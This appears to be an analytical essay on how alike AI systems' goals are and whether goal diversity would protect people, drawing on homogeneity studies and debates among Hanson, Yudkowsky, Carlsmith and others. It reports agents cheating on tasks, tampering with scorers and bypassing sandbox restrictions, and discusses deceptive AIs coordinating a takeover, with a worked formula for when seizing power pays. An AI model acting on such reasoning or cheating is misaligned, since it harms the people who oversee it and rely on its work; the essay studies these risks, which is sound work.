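In another essay, Millidge compared AIs that exchange weights and internal states to bacteria, which can pass genes directly to their neighbours. He thought such exchanges could make a population of AIs change quickly and become more alike. But a good tool can also spread among AIs that keep using it for different goals, just as a gene for antibiotic resistance can spread through many kinds of bacteria without turning them into one kind.

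### Mergers

Two AIs with different goals could end their rivalry by building a successor that serves both. Suppose one wants paper clips and controls 60% of the resources, and the other wants staples and controls 40%. If they fought, the first might have a 60% chance of winning, but the fight would destroy 30% of the resources. If the winner took the rest, they would end up on average with 42% and 28% of the original resources. Both would do better with a successor that used 60% for clips and 40% for staples.

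The successor's goal needs careful wording. The obvious choice is to maximise

0.6 × clips + 0.4 × staples.

If each unit of metal makes either one clip or one staple, this successor makes nothing but clips, because every clip is worth more to it. The staple AI would never agree. They could instead have it maximise

0.6 × log(clips) + 0.4 × log(staples).

Each additional clip is then worth less than the one before, and the best plan is to use exactly 60% of the metal for clips. They could also keep the simple sum and draw lots to decide which of them gets the larger weight.

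Two AIs that understand the benefits of merging may still fail to merge. Hanson points out that even agents with perfectly matched values can coordinate badly. Each AI also has to be sure that the other will hand over its resources, because an AI gains even more if it accepts the benefits of cooperation and keeps its own share. Building the successor together could help, since both AIs could check the work as they go and transfer resources in stages. They would then not have to search each other's weights for a hidden goal. But they would need to know how to give the new AI exactly the goal they had agreed on, which is the alignment problem that Salib expects to hold back self-improvement.

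Before the merger, the effective number of goals is 1/(0.6² + 0.4²), or about 1.9. Afterwards it is 1, even though the world contains as many clips and staples as it would if the two AIs had kept their own goals and divided the metal peacefully. A low count can therefore result from either a compromise or a conquest, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which occurred.

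## How alike are the goals of today's AI systems?

Common designs, copied weights and similar training are reasons to expect AI systems to have similar goals. Models already in use show one sign of such similarity. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 language models to name a tree, and 95% of the answers were "oak". But models differ greatly in how often they cheat at their work, even when the same company made them.

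Neither result measures goals directly. Researchers use four main kinds of test, and each measures something different:

- **Forced choices** ask a model which of two outcomes it prefers. This resembles a goal, since a goal ranks outcomes, but the answer costs the model nothing and doesn't show that it would work towards the outcome it picked.
- **Moral dilemmas** make values conflict. The model is usually giving advice about somebody else's life, though.
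- **Open-ended prompts**, such as a request for a metaphor, measure the variety of a model's ideas. They are the furthest from goals, because people who like the same metaphor can want opposite things.
- **Agent tasks** record what a model does when it has tools and a chance to break the rules. A goal has to show up in actions eventually, but these tasks are short and the instructions supply most of the aim.

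### Do models rank outcomes alike?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The models had to choose one of the two. Each pair appeared in both orders, because the order can affect the choice.

The team then gave every outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², chosen to fit the model's choices as well as possible. The probability that the model prefers x to y is

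P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average utility one point above y's and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick x 84% of the time.

These utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. They also partly matched behaviour outside the test. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

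Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar utilities. They suspected that overlapping training data was the cause. The models' preferences on 150 proposed US policies also clustered closely together.

Part of this trend could come from noise. Smaller models choose less consistently, and random variation makes any two sets of preferences look less alike. For correlations, the usual formula is

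observed similarity = true similarity × √(r₁r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two measurements. Suppose the true similarity is always 0.8. Two models with a reliability of 0.5 would appear to have a similarity of 0.40, and two with a reliability of 0.9 would appear to have one of 0.72. The measured similarity nearly doubles although the underlying preferences are no closer.

Researchers also disagree about how coherent the preferences are. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models formed a preference cycle (x over y, y over z, z over x) less than 1% of the time. MINT Research used a stricter test. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B, just as someone who prefers £100 to a parrot should also prefer £110 to the parrot. It concluded that language models still have some way to go before they are fully coherent agents. The two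 findings are compatible, because three outcomes drawn at random usually differ so much in value that even an erratic chooser will rank them consistently.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* applies a similar method to six newer models from five companies. Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2026), who built the dashboard, asked each model, for example, which of two people, companies or countries it would rather see gain influence. They report "clear differences" in whom the models favour. Parikh cites the same dashboard as evidence that models' rankings are nearly identical. Both descriptions could be fair, since two long rankings can agree on almost all names and still differ on a few.

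Questionnaires give a mixed picture of how alike AI models' values are. The Decoder's *Interactive demo shows AI models have opinions* describes a multiple-choice question about the model's favourite person, with Gandhi and four technology executives among the options. Over ten runs, nearly every model picked Gandhi, but two Grok models always picked Elon Musk, who runs the company that made them. According to the investor Tunguz, *The Economist* gave 25 models a broader questionnaire, the World Values Survey, which researchers have used to compare countries since 1981. Most models valued self-expression over basic collective needs, but they still differed widely.

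Models also agree on some broad priorities when they give advice. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second*, had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash choose between two options in each of 5,728 real dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums, such as whether to move to a city or stay in a small town. GPT-4o had labelled each option with the value behind it, and the researchers grouped the labels into four broad values. All three models favoured exploration and growth over benevolence and connection. About 92.5% of choices stayed the same when the options swapped places, so their order explains little of this preference. But models that share broad priorities can still disagree about many individual dilemmas.

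Two models can give identical answers and still have different goals, because preferences can be indexical, meaning that they refer to whoever holds them, like a wish for one's own reward. In Mazeika and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's choices put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. A rival model that answered the same way would be favouring itself, not GPT-4o. Researchers could check for this by comparing models separately on outcomes that mention "you" and outcomes that don't.

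### Rivers, oaks and serendipity

The best-known evidence that AI systems are alike comes from their answers to open-ended prompts. In the main example in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors involving time. The paper describes the results as two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. It measured similarity with text embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. Even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61% of pairs of answers to the same prompt had a similarity above 0.8, out of a maximum of 1. Answers to unrelated prompts typically scored about 0.11.

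Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind*, argue that unrelated prompts are too easy a comparison, because any two answers to the same question share a topic and usually a format, whoever wrote them. They therefore looked at pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically had similarity scores of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. The original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real, but less than it first appeared.

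Schaeffer and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 label what each metaphor compared time to. In 2,150 answers from 43 of the models in the original study, 90% used a river and only 3% used weaving. Because one idea dominated and the others were rare, the models look even more alike on this prompt than two clusters would suggest. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics the team tested with newer models, so it is a poor example of how models behave in general.

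A larger problem was that *Artificial Hivemind* included no human answers for comparison, and people have also called time a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online for three prompts, but suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

Parikh avoided this problem by using records from before chatbots existed. The October 2026 version of the census asked each model eight times for a one-word answer in each of 95 categories, and eight times to "pick a word". For 20 categories, Parikh could compare the models' answers with the first answers US students gave in a study from about 2004. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. For example, 31% of the students named oak as their first tree.

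Countries were the clearest exception. Two-thirds of the students named the United States, where they lived, but the models named it only twice in 820 answers and spread their choices over Japan, France, Canada and others. When people answer a question by referring to themselves, their answers can therefore be more alike than the models' answers.

Models that avoided the usual answer often gave the same alternative. For condiments, mustard made up 91% of the answers other than ketchup. When Parikh asked models to pick any word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

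Some models gave more typical answers than others. Parikh scored each model by the average of −log₂ p, where p is roughly the share of other models' answers that match its own. An answer that matches half of the others scores 1 bit, and one that matches a quarter scores 2. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most typical, at 1.00, and Microsoft's Phi-4 the least, at 5.30. Part of the difference comes from random sampling. When Parikh had each model give its most likely answer every time, Phi-4's score fell to 3.32.

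### More like themselves, but not more like each other

Naming a tree gives a model no chance to show how it writes. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared longer answers from 18 models on 25 measures, from word choice to the use of headings. For each measure they calculated

N = (R − B)/(R − W),

where W is the average difference between two answers by the same model to the same prompt, B is the difference between answers by different models to the same prompt, and R is the difference between two answers picked at random across all models and prompts. N is 1 if different models vary no more than one model does across repeated attempts. It is 0 if their answers are as different as random pairs.

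| Measure | Same model (W) | Different models (B) | Random pair (R) | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall meaning (embeddings) | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.91 |
| Meaning, sentence by sentence | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.81 |
| Overlap in wording (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.34 |
| How the answer opens | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.12 |

The models mostly said similar things in different words. Embeddings give the highest similarity score of the 25 measures, but they can fail to reflect differences that people notice. One pair of answers had an embedding similarity of 0.85, yet human judges rated the pair's overall similarity only 2 out of 5.

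Qiu and colleagues also followed five families of open-weight models from 2024 to 2026, using one model per family per year. Answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while answers from different models became less alike on 14 of 21. The two measures of meaning gave opposite results, with the distance between models falling by 10% on embeddings but rising by 9.6% on the sentence-by-sentence comparison. The second result probably deserves more weight, because the sentence-by-sentence comparison agreed better with people's judgements of meaning (a correlation of 0.61, against 0.42 for embeddings).

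These models were fairly small, and their sizes and designs changed from year to year, so larger commercial models could have developed differently. Parikh's one-word answers show no common trend among commercial models either, once small and large models are separated. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen became more typical with successive releases, but several recent Claude models became less typical.

### How often do agents cheat?

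AI systems can differ much more in their behaviour than in their answers. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which reports how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a file that another team was still using.

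Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, so the rates of two models from the same company differed almost eightfold.

Small gaps in this ranking may mean little. With 25 scenarios, a model that always cheats in one of them and never in the others scores 4%, which is about what the two Claude models scored. The gap between 8% and 63% is far too large to come from one or two scenarios.

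A different test found much less variety. The UK's AI Security Institute counted how often each model cheated in 475 runs on hacking tasks. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. The differences among the three GPT models could be chance. But models with similar rates cheated in different ways. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the GPT-5 models mostly attacked other systems or searched the internet, while Claude models bypassed the restrictions of their test environment. The institute concluded that cheating depends substantially on training techniques, including alignment training, and not just on capability.

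The institute also found that a model's account of itself can be a poor guide to its behaviour. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models described the attempts as wrong less than half the time, and often as allowed. Models could therefore give similar answers to a questionnaire about honesty and still behave very differently when carrying out tasks.

However, differences in the cheating rates don't necessarily reflect differences in goals. If two models were both trying to get a high score, the one better at noticing tests might cheat less in them. A model could also cheat because it misunderstood the rules.

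### Likeness without copying

Models can be alike without having copied one another, because they learn from much the same web text, and their developers use similar methods and compete for similar customers.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable*, looked for similarities in base models, which are trained to predict text but not yet trained as assistants. They fine-tuned a base version of Llama 3.1 on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors dealt with the topics they would test or used the comparisons they expected. The model still produced one comparison clearly more often than any other for four of the five topics.

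After training on one example of a metaphor comparing time to a sandwich, the model still used a river in 48% of its metaphors about time. It began to pick up the sandwich metaphor only when the training data contained the example five to seven times.

Fortier and colleagues also got base models to repeat themselves without fine-tuning by putting "Sure! Happy to help." before the start of a metaphor, as an assistant might. Llama 3.1 then compared time to a river in 87% of cases, while OLMo 3 compared it to a thief in 85% and Qwen3 did so in 76%. The three models, which were trained separately, each favoured a familiar image, but not all the same one.

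Parikh's results fit this account. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B gave the census's most common answer 23% of the time. The first stage of fine-tuning raised this to 54%, and later stages changed it little. But in several base models, the census's most common answer was already the most probable of the usual candidates in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Fine-tuning seems mainly to make models more likely to give an answer that they already favoured.

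Word frequency in web text doesn't determine the models' answers on its own. Potatoes come up more often in writing than carrots, yet 92% of the vegetables the models named were carrots. The models' favourite answer was the one that appears most often in writing, out of all the answers they gave, in only 14 of the 96 categories.

Training methods and commercial demands could also help explain why the models are alike. Parikh notes that, in *Artificial Hivemind*, AI judges and reward models preferred the typical answers, so developers who use such judges in training may independently push their models in the same direction. Companies that sell a general assistant also have little reason to reward eccentric answers. In the census, the leading US developers' models averaged 1.54 bits, while models that hobbyists had tuned or that developers had given a persona averaged 2.50. That fits a commercial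 explanation, but the models in the two groups also differed in size and age.

Developers can change how typical a model is without training a new base model. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 descend from the same base model, but they scored 1.61 and 3.23 bits and had different favourite answers in 40 of the 96 categories.

None of this rules out copying. Fortier and colleagues did not analyse their base models' training text, and the web already contained a good deal of AI writing when developers trained them. Fine-tuning data is another possible route. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B never picked "serendipity" in 199 answers, but after the first stage of fine-tuning it did so 14% of the time. The fine-tuning data included simulated output from a random-word tool, in which "serendipity" was the most common word. If another model wrote that output, OLMo may have learned that model's word preferences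 from it. However, Parikh found the word in only 395 of 2.15 million examples, and the link is only a correlation.

### How to tell copying from a common cause

A shared taste for an obscure tree is stronger evidence that one AI copied another than a shared taste for oak, which both could easily have arrived at independently. Parikh looked for shared rare answers among all 5,460 pairs of models. No pair shared more than their general habits would predict, though 96 prompts were probably too few to detect an excess in a single pair. When Parikh pooled the results by family, models in the same family did share specific rare answers. The closest match for 56 of 93 models was a relative, compared with about 43 expected from general habits alone. Inheritance would produce this pattern, but relatives often share training data as well as weights, so the data could also explain it.

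Experiments could separate the causes better:

- **Plant a marker.** A developer could give a model a harmless, arbitrary preference and watch for it in other companies' later models. Older web text and customers' demands would not produce it. The owl experiments on distillation used the same logic in the laboratory.
- **Change the date of the data.** Researchers could train some models only on text from before ChatGPT and others on recent text, then fine-tune both in the same way. If the first group were just as alike, AI writing on the web could not be the main cause.
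- **Mix and match the stages.** Three base models and three sets of fine-tuning data make nine combinations. If models with the same fine-tuning data resembled one another whatever their base, the data would be responsible. Comparing sets written by people with sets written by AI would then show how much of the effect was copying.
- **Change the customer.** Copies of one model could learn from the ratings of different buyers, such as novelists and accountants. If the copies grew apart, then similar customers probably help to keep commercial models alike.

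These experiments would be expensive with frontier models, but small open models would be a reasonable start. The experiments should also measure behaviour, because a study that traced only favourite words could explain why models all say "oak" without explaining why some cheat so much more than others.

### From wording to goals

The strongest evidence is about wording. Models remain easy to tell apart by how they write, and in some ways their wording has become more distinct. Their ideas are more alike than their words, especially when the answer is short and one choice is an obvious favourite.

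Models' opinions tend to agree on broad priorities and differ on particular people, companies and beliefs. Much of the evidence for this comes from choices with no consequences, and some of the apparent convergence among capable models may exist only because they answer more consistently.

The dispositions researchers have measured in agents can vary widely. Training can evidently produce models that cheat often and models that rarely do, so a common design and similar web data don't determine how an AI behaves. This supports Rohin Shah's view that shared algorithms need not lead to similar alignment. Cheating is only one disposition, though, and others may vary less.

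Researchers can say very little about AI systems' *goals* in the full sense. Most of today's agents get their immediate aims from whoever is using them. To find out whether a model has lasting aims of its own, researchers would have to give it time, resources and freedom to choose, then see what it consistently worked towards. They would have to repeat this with many models to estimate how similar their goals are, and the effective number of goals depends on that similarity. The current evidence is compatible with almost any number, and some models may have no lasting goals at all.

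## Would a variety of AI goals protect people?

If AIs become much more capable than people and still have many different goals, people's safety will depend on whether any of those goals favour people, and on whether AIs with different goals can strike bargains that leave people out.

| | AIs need the same institutions as people | AIs can bargain without people |
|---|---|---|
| No AI's goal favours people | People keep what the law protects | People can lose everything |
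| Some AIs' goals favour people | People have legal protection and allies | People get what their allies can win for them |

Hanson thinks the institutions would protect people even if no AI cared about them. Yudkowsky expects AIs that don't care about people and don't need them.

### Law instead of shared values

Hanson has argued that people should judge future AIs much as they judge a country to retire in. People choosing such a country look for friends, low prices and safety from theft and violence, and rarely check whether its inhabitants share their values. While AIs are about as capable as people, both sides can profit from trade. Once AIs are far more capable, people will have little to sell and will live off what they own. Hanson thinks people could live comfortably this way if AIs kept the peace with them under the same law that AIs used among themselves.

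In the 2008 debate, Hanson said that large groups cooperate through institutions such as property rights, so AIs wouldn't want to damage the institutions that kept them from fighting each other. He thought they would find it very hard to organise the extermination of humans while keeping those institutions intact. His argument requires AIs to depend on institutions that also protect people, but it doesn't require any AI to care about people.

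In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson argues that modest savings and secure property rights could support many descendants among much richer neighbours. For example, if the economy grew a thousandfold and people still owned a thousandth of it, they would own as much as the whole world does today. He adds that different tastes can reduce conflict, since someone who wants a sea view loses less to rich neighbours who prefer mountains. Different tastes may help less with AIs, because nearly any ambitious goal requires energy, land and computing power.

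Hanson expected people to keep only some of their current legal claims. He thought future societies would refuse to enforce a system that gave most of their income to a few ancient owners, but would probably enforce limited rights, such as rights to land or sunlight. Yudkowsky asked how a poor majority of AIs would replace the first kind of system. The question is awkward for Hanson because AIs that could agree to cancel people's large claims might also agree to cancel the small ones.

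Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* argues that AIs would have a selfish reason not to take people's property. Even if the theft was easy, each AI would have to worry that its own property might be taken next. AXRP's *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, adds that AIs with property would come to rely on the whole system and would lose a great deal by undermining it. The argument is strongest for an AI that expects newer models to overtake it, since one that expected to stay ahead would have much less to fear.

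Today's AIs own nothing, so they have no such stake. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that current law puts humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer peace to mutual attack. In a made-up example, each side gets 3 if neither attacks and 1 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side therefore does better by attacking whether it expects peace (4 instead of 3) or an attack (1 instead of 0).

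Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, hold property and sue, as companies can. If the resulting trade made peace worth 5 to each side, a side that expected peace would no longer gain by attacking. It would still attack if it expected an attack, so the two sides would also need some trust. But people will have less to trade as AIs improve. By the time people live as Hanson's retirees, most of their protection would have to come from AIs' fear of being attacked next.

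### Rivals as a check

Different AIs might also watch one another. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that a world with many AI systems has no single point of failure, and that many organisations will test AIs for deception more thoroughly than one would. It acknowledges that more people in such a world could get the means to launch biological or cyber attacks, and that one AI after another might try to take over.

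A different model may refuse to go along with the others, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Vaid's experiments on cheating. But Opus had been instructed to report the faulty test and lost nothing by doing so. An AI that could benefit from a conspiracy would need a stronger reason to expose it, such as a goal that favours people or a reward larger than its share of the gains.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* also suggests that AIs able to read each other's code could make agreements that people can't, because each could check in advance how the other would behave. That ability could help keep the peace, but it could also help AIs agree on a plan that leaves people out.

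### Could AIs keep the law and drop the people?

Yudkowsky told Hanson that it is much easier to argue that no AI will leave the other AIs behind than to argue that AIs as a group won't leave people behind. He thought that unless AIs had some built-in regard for people, they would all gain by cutting the "statue-slow, defenseless, noncontributing humans" out of the system, and could easily coordinate to do so.

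Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about why people cooperate. Yudkowsky attributed much cooperation to honour and group morality, which people need because they can't watch everyone who might betray them. He argued that an AI could monitor all its investments at once and inspect its advisers' source code, so it would have less use for morality or human courts. Hanson replied that most economists would disagree. He said purely selfish creatures would have to put more resources into policing their neighbours, but large-scale cooperation already depends on institutions. He also asked why an AI should be purely selfish just because nobody had specifically designed it to be friendly.

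Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that even if Hanson is right that AIs would need institutions, AIs could change whom those institutions protect. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that nobody distrusts a farmer for taking eggs from his hens. An AI could likewise take people's property without seeming like a thief to other AIs. Humans gave dodos no property rights, and until fairly recently they often ignored the property rights of humans from other cultures.

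The supplement also describes an imaginary city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make all the important decisions. The humans living there would very likely change those laws eventually, though nobody can say when.

A defender of Hanson's view can answer that AIs would start out under laws that cover people, and that it would be hard to move in small, safe steps to a system that excludes people. Each AI would have to trust the others not to go on to exclude other AIs. But the difference between humans and AIs is unusually clear, which makes it a natural place to stop. It would be less natural if people and AIs owned the same companies or if some AIs were much more powerful than others.

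The If Anyone Builds It supplement suggests that AIs might establish trust by inspecting each other's minds, redesigning themselves so that others could see they were honest, or jointly building a successor that served each of them. According to the supplement, people couldn't take part in these bargains because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from a trap. This argument depends on AIs becoming good at verifying each other's intentions while people remain bad at it. Neither AIs nor people can do this reliably yet, and if people get the same tools at about the same time, they could join some of the bargains.

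### A thousand strange goals

Another page of the supplement, *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, argues that a thousand AIs are no safer than one if they want a thousand slightly different strange things. To protect people, at least some of the AIs would have to want human flourishing so specifically that flourishing people were the best way to achieve their goals. If developers could make one AI in ten like this, those AIs might be able to bargain for a tenth of the universe. Yudkowsky and Soares think developers are nowhere near that success rate.

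Their conclusion depends on just how low the rate is. If each of n AIs has an independent chance p of favouring people, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each of a thousand AIs independently has a probability p of being friendly, the chance that at least one is friendly is 63% when p is one in a thousand, but only 0.1% when p is one in a million. The AIs may not be independent. If developers train them all in the same way and they succeed or fail together, the chance stays at p however many there are. A single friendly AI would also need enough power or legal protection to make the others respect its share.

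The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the claim, called value fragility, that a future optimised very hard for one set of values will be worth little by the standards of a slightly different set. He extends it to a world with many powerful agents. If one agent fills its part of the universe with paper clips, another with staples and a third with drawing pins, the result is more varied than a universe of paper clips but no better for people.

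Carlsmith notes that many people still expect a spread of power to help, and he considers three possible reasons. One of the agents might happen to share your values, though an exact match is unlikely. Competition might keep everyone from pursuing their goals to extremes, or something healthy might emerge when different agents have to deal with each other. He finds the last two ideas worth exploring but doesn't see how either would make the future better for someone whose values no agent holds.

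However, he isn't convinced of value fragility. Paper clips are an extreme example, and an AI with a slightly wrong idea of being helpful and harmless might behave well except under extreme conditions. An AI could also care somewhat about others getting what *they* want, which would benefit people even if it didn't share their exact values.

A spread of power may do more to discourage a takeover than to improve what happens after one. Carlsmith points out that an AI that needs many partners to seize power will get a smaller share of the gains. Suppose that an AI values resources in proportion to their amount and gets nothing if a takeover fails. It gains from an attempt only if

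chance of success × its share afterwards > its share in peacetime.

An AI that peacefully controls 10% of resources would gain from trying to take everything alone, even with a 50% chance of success. If it needed nine equal partners, it could expect at most 10% from a victory, so it would gain nothing even if success were certain. But an AI that owned 1% would join the same group if the group had a better than one in ten chance of success. Power-sharing therefore works best if AIs already have something to lose. It also works better if they are easily satisfied, since an AI that can get nearly everything it wants from a few resources has little reason to fight for more.

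### If AIs are aligned or misaligned together

Hubinger expects AIs to be much alike. If nearly all of them are aligned or nearly all are misaligned, there won't be a mix in which aligned AIs can defend people against misaligned ones. AIs with similar designs or the same weights would also coordinate easily, which would reduce the danger of wars between them but would be bad for people if the AIs were misaligned. And people would have to align the first advanced AI properly, because its successors would tend to inherit any fault.

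Hubinger also expected fewer warnings if AIs had similar goals. A deceptive AI might reveal itself by acting too early if it feared that a rival would act first or that a replacement would have different goals. If all the deceptive AIs had similar goals, they could wait until they were strong enough and then turn on people together.

Shah, who had pointed out that humans are alike and still fail to coordinate, listed five ways in which people might get a warning:

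- A crude AI does something bad that shows what more capable versions would do.
- A misaligned AI tries to deceive people and gets caught.
- An AI that is about to be replaced takes a risk that it knows will probably fail.
- Researchers demonstrate that an AI is misaligned.
- Another AI demonstrates it.

Shah thought that similarity between AIs would mainly remove the last of these. Hubinger replied that a coordinated group would make fewer mistakes, and that an AI would have less reason to gamble if its replacement would share its goals. When they discussed warnings, Hubinger was thinking of a deployed AI that causes obvious harm, while Shah would also count laboratory results that convince experts.

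Another participant compared the AIs to a ship's crew planning a mutiny. The sailors keep quiet until enough of them have joined, so the captain may get no warning even if discontent has grown slowly. Shah accepted that the first serious attempt to take over the world might succeed, but he expected AIs to be caught in smaller deceptions before then, as humans are.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents provided some evidence for both men. The agents, mostly copies of one model, coordinated with little difficulty, as Hubinger would predict. But people discovered the attack and learned from it, which fits Shah's expectation of early warnings. The attack doesn't settle their disagreement about AIs that hide a long-term goal, because these agents were mainly concerned with their test.

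### Forethought's model of moral diversity

If people manage to keep control of AI, the goals that matter will be those of the people who direct it. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* asks how many such powerholders would give the best chance of a very good future. It assumes that any two of them differ about as much as two randomly chosen living humans, and divides them into four types:

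- **Bodhisattvas** pursue the correct values, whatever those are, and want to fill as much of the universe as possible with flourishing beings.
- **Rivals** want the same distant resources for something incompatible.
- **Easygoers** are satisfied with a good life nearby and care little about distant galaxies.
- **Destroyers** would ruin everything if they could.

Suppose that the powerholders auction off space. Easygoers buy what is close, and bodhisattvas and rivals split the rest. With B bodhisattvas and R rivals, the future achieves B/(B + R) of its possible value, or nothing if there is even one destroyer. If the three rare types occur at rates p, q and d, the expected value with N powerholders is

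p/(p + q) × [(1 − d)ᴺ − (1 − p − q − d)ᴺ].

The table uses Forethought's example of one bodhisattva and one rival per 10,000 people. The last column adds one destroyer per 100,000, which is within the range Forethought guesses.

| Powerholders | Expected value, no destroyers | Expected value with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
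| 1,000,000 | 50% | 0% |

Adding powerholders helps at first because a small group probably contains no bodhisattva. Once the group is large enough, adding more people mainly increases the risk of including a destroyer. Forethought thinks one person is fairly unlikely to be able to ruin everything, so it gives this risk less weight than the benefits.

The case for up to a million powerholders rests partly on goods that everyone values a little. Suppose each person values a unit spent on such a good m times as much as a unit spent on their own favourite project. If N people each contribute one unit, each gives up 1 and gains mN, so they all benefit if N is greater than 1/m. Forethought guesses m could be anywhere from one in a million to 1. A million people could therefore fund even the least valued of these goods, if they could make a binding agreement on that scale.

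Powerholders might also think better if others challenged their views. Forethought expects most of this benefit from the first 10 to 100 people, and further gains up to about 10,000 people as supporters of rare but important ideas join. Together, these estimates favour roughly 10,000 to a million powerholders.

The numbers depend heavily on guesses. Forethought estimates that anywhere from one in four people to one in a million are bodhisattvas. People who seize power together are usually more alike than strangers, so 10,000 of them would provide less variety than the model assumes. The model also leaves out fairness, and Forethought thinks the best number overall is probably higher than this range.

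Forethought designed the model for people, and it produces a bleaker result when applied to AIs whose goals are all strange. If none of the AIs favours people, p and the expected value are both zero, however many AIs there are. The more encouraging figures also assume that the auction is honest and that everyone respects the results, and Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about those assumptions.
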